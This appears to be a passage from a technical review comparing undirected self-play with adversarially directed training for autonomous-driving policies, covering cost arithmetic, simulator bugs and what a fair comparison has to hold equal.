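Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *SHRED*. They trained vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each type with its own dynamics and rewards. For comparison, they trained only the vehicles, among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, using the same maps, vehicle dynamics and vehicle rewards. Mixed training scored 67.50 on the 80 InterPlan scenes, compared with 54.19 for vehicle-only training. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the scores were closer, at 70.14 and 66.65. Training with more varied partners can thus improve a driver considerably without any search for its weaknesses.

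Adding direction to self-play does not always help. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) describes agents that can switch between normal driving and a probing mode, in which they earn reward for changes in an estimate of uncertainty. In normal mode, the resulting policy beat a strong ordinary self-play baseline, but none of the other tested methods with switchable behaviour did.

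*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Its two policies scored 30 and 29 on CARLA's official test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. In some red-light violations, the car had learned to swing into the oncoming lane to get around the line that triggers the penalty. The experiment is not a clean test of Gigaflow, because it used networks about a tenth of the size and trained without CARLA's maps, for 630 years of driving with one policy and 57 with the other.

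Sisask and colleagues also found that testing a policy only against copies of itself can hide a problem. They set up 63 encounters in which two cars running the same policy would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, the opposite of what a human driver would expect. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, likewise warn that pure self-play can produce effective conventions that are incompatible with people. To correct this, they add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to training. More self-play would not necessarily help, because copies that share the wrong rule have no collisions to learn from.

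### What direction saves, and what it costs

Suppose a danger has probability $p$ per episode and the learner needs to see it 100 times. Undirected training takes $100/p$ episodes on average. If direction makes the danger $k$ times as frequent, and finding that direction costs $C$ episodes, the net saving is

$$\frac{100}{p}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) - C.$$

The table uses $k = 1{,}000$ and a search that costs 10 million episodes.

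| Probability per episode | Undirected episodes | Directed episodes | Saving before search | Saving after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 99,900 | Loss of 9.9 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 100,000 | 99.9 million | 89.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 100 million | 99.9 billion | 99.89 billion |

Gigaflow simulates 4.4 billion agent steps per hour, which is about 3.7 million episodes of the maximum length, 1,200 steps, if each agent's drive counts as one episode. Collecting 100 examples of a danger that occurs in one in a thousand episodes would therefore take under two minutes. For a one-in-a-million danger, it would take 27 hours and cost about $1,000, probably less than designing an adversary. For a one-in-a-billion danger, it would take about three years and cost $1 million, and a whole Gigaflow training run would contain such a danger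 less than once on average. Collisions that need several unusual moves from several robots can easily be this rare.

Another advantage of undirected training is that it gives practice with every danger at once. If 1,000 different dangers each occur in one in a million episodes, the same 100 million episodes supply about 100 examples of each. If each danger needed its own search, directed training would take 10.1 billion episodes, or 101 times as many. An adversary has to find many kinds of danger in one search to compete.

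The search can also take more episodes when the danger is rarer. If an adversary can only find its first accident by chance, a one-in-a-billion danger takes a billion episodes to find on average. Another 100 million for practice brings the total to 1.1 billion, so direction reduces the number of training episodes by a factor of about 91 instead of 1,000.

All of this depends on how much computation each simulated step takes. Gigaflow is fast partly because it gives agents the positions and speeds of other road users directly. Wu and colleagues note that simulators that render camera images, such as CARLA, run at only tens of frames per second. At 50 steps per second, one such simulator would need more than 600 years for a trillion steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a faster simulator to train from images, but replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation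 that needs fewer steps. When each step takes a lot of computation, directed exploration can save more computation than it adds, even when the dangers it searches for are fairly common.

At very low accident rates, errors in the simulator also matter more. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare software bugs came to dominate the recorded collisions, and they watched videos of incidents to find and remove the bugs. Undirected training might eventually produce 100 examples of a one-in-a-billion event, but most of them could be bugs. An adversary may find the same bugs sooner and learn to exploit them.

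### What a comparison has to hold equal

A fair comparison first needs to give each method the same amount of simulation. That total should include the adversary's training, any comparison agents, the runs used to choose starting states and the steps that a filter discards. Counting only the learner's episodes leaves out most of the simulation that some directed methods use.

Two networks can receive similar amounts of training by one measure and very different amounts by another. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks on the same type of hardware for a similar time. The simpler network processed 630 years of driving and the more complex one 57, but the complex one collided less often on Waymax, in 2.20% of scenes compared with 4.32%. If the networks had been compared at equal driving experience, the simpler one's training would have stopped within the first day. Studies should therefore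 report both simulated steps and computing time.

Methods can also be compared by the number of training updates. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play policies trained for 4,800 updates with a policy trained for 2,400 updates to drive one car in traffic. Average performance was about the same, so self-play had no consistent advantage despite twice as many updates. How the methods would compare after equal numbers of updates remains unknown.

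The methods being compared also need the same reward and constraint, but E2C was compared with an unconstrained baseline. Chang and colleagues' comparison is more informative because both policies had the same vehicle rewards.

A fair comparison needs a test that comes from neither method. An adversary's scenarios favour the learner that trained on them, as the tests with SAGE showed, and traffic made of copies of the learner's own policy favours self-play. An outside benchmark only partly solves this. Another group built InterPlan, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its hazards resemble scenes their policy had practised.

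*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses two checks for policies trained by self-play. The first places the policy among recorded human traffic, which cannot react to it. The second pairs policies from separate training runs, which may have learned different conventions but may still share habits from their training method. A stronger test would add reactive partners that come from neither of the methods being compared.

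The test must also be large enough to detect rare failures. If a policy completes $n$ independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about $3/n$. A perfect result on 335 scenes therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure, or a carefully reweighted test.

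Studies should report ordinary performance alongside the collision rate, and should also report harm during training if any of the training involves real machines. Researchers should repeat the whole training process several times. For instance, TerraZero's lead of 0.39 points over Gigaflow on val14 is based on a single trained policy and could be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method.

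### When the accounting changes the winner

Suppose two methods train robots for the warehouse junction, with the same reward, cost threshold and independent test. After undirected training, the collision rate in the test is 2% divided by the square root of the number of training episodes in millions, so it is 2% after 1 million episodes and 1% after 4 million. After directed training, the rate is 1.2% when the learner has trained for 1 million episodes against an adversary, but the adversary first needed 3 million episodes of its own.

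| What the comparison counts | Episodes charged to each method | Directed | Undirected | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's episodes only | 1 million | 1.2% | 2.0% | Directed |
| All simulated episodes | 4 million | 1.2% | 1.0% | Undirected |
| All episodes, with the adversary shared by ten learners | 1.3 million | 1.2% | 1.75% | Directed |

The first row leaves out three quarters of the simulation that the directed method used. The third row assumes that the same adversary works equally well for ten different learners, so it counts only 300,000 of the adversary's episodes towards each learner. If the adversary has to retrain for every new learner, the second row applies.
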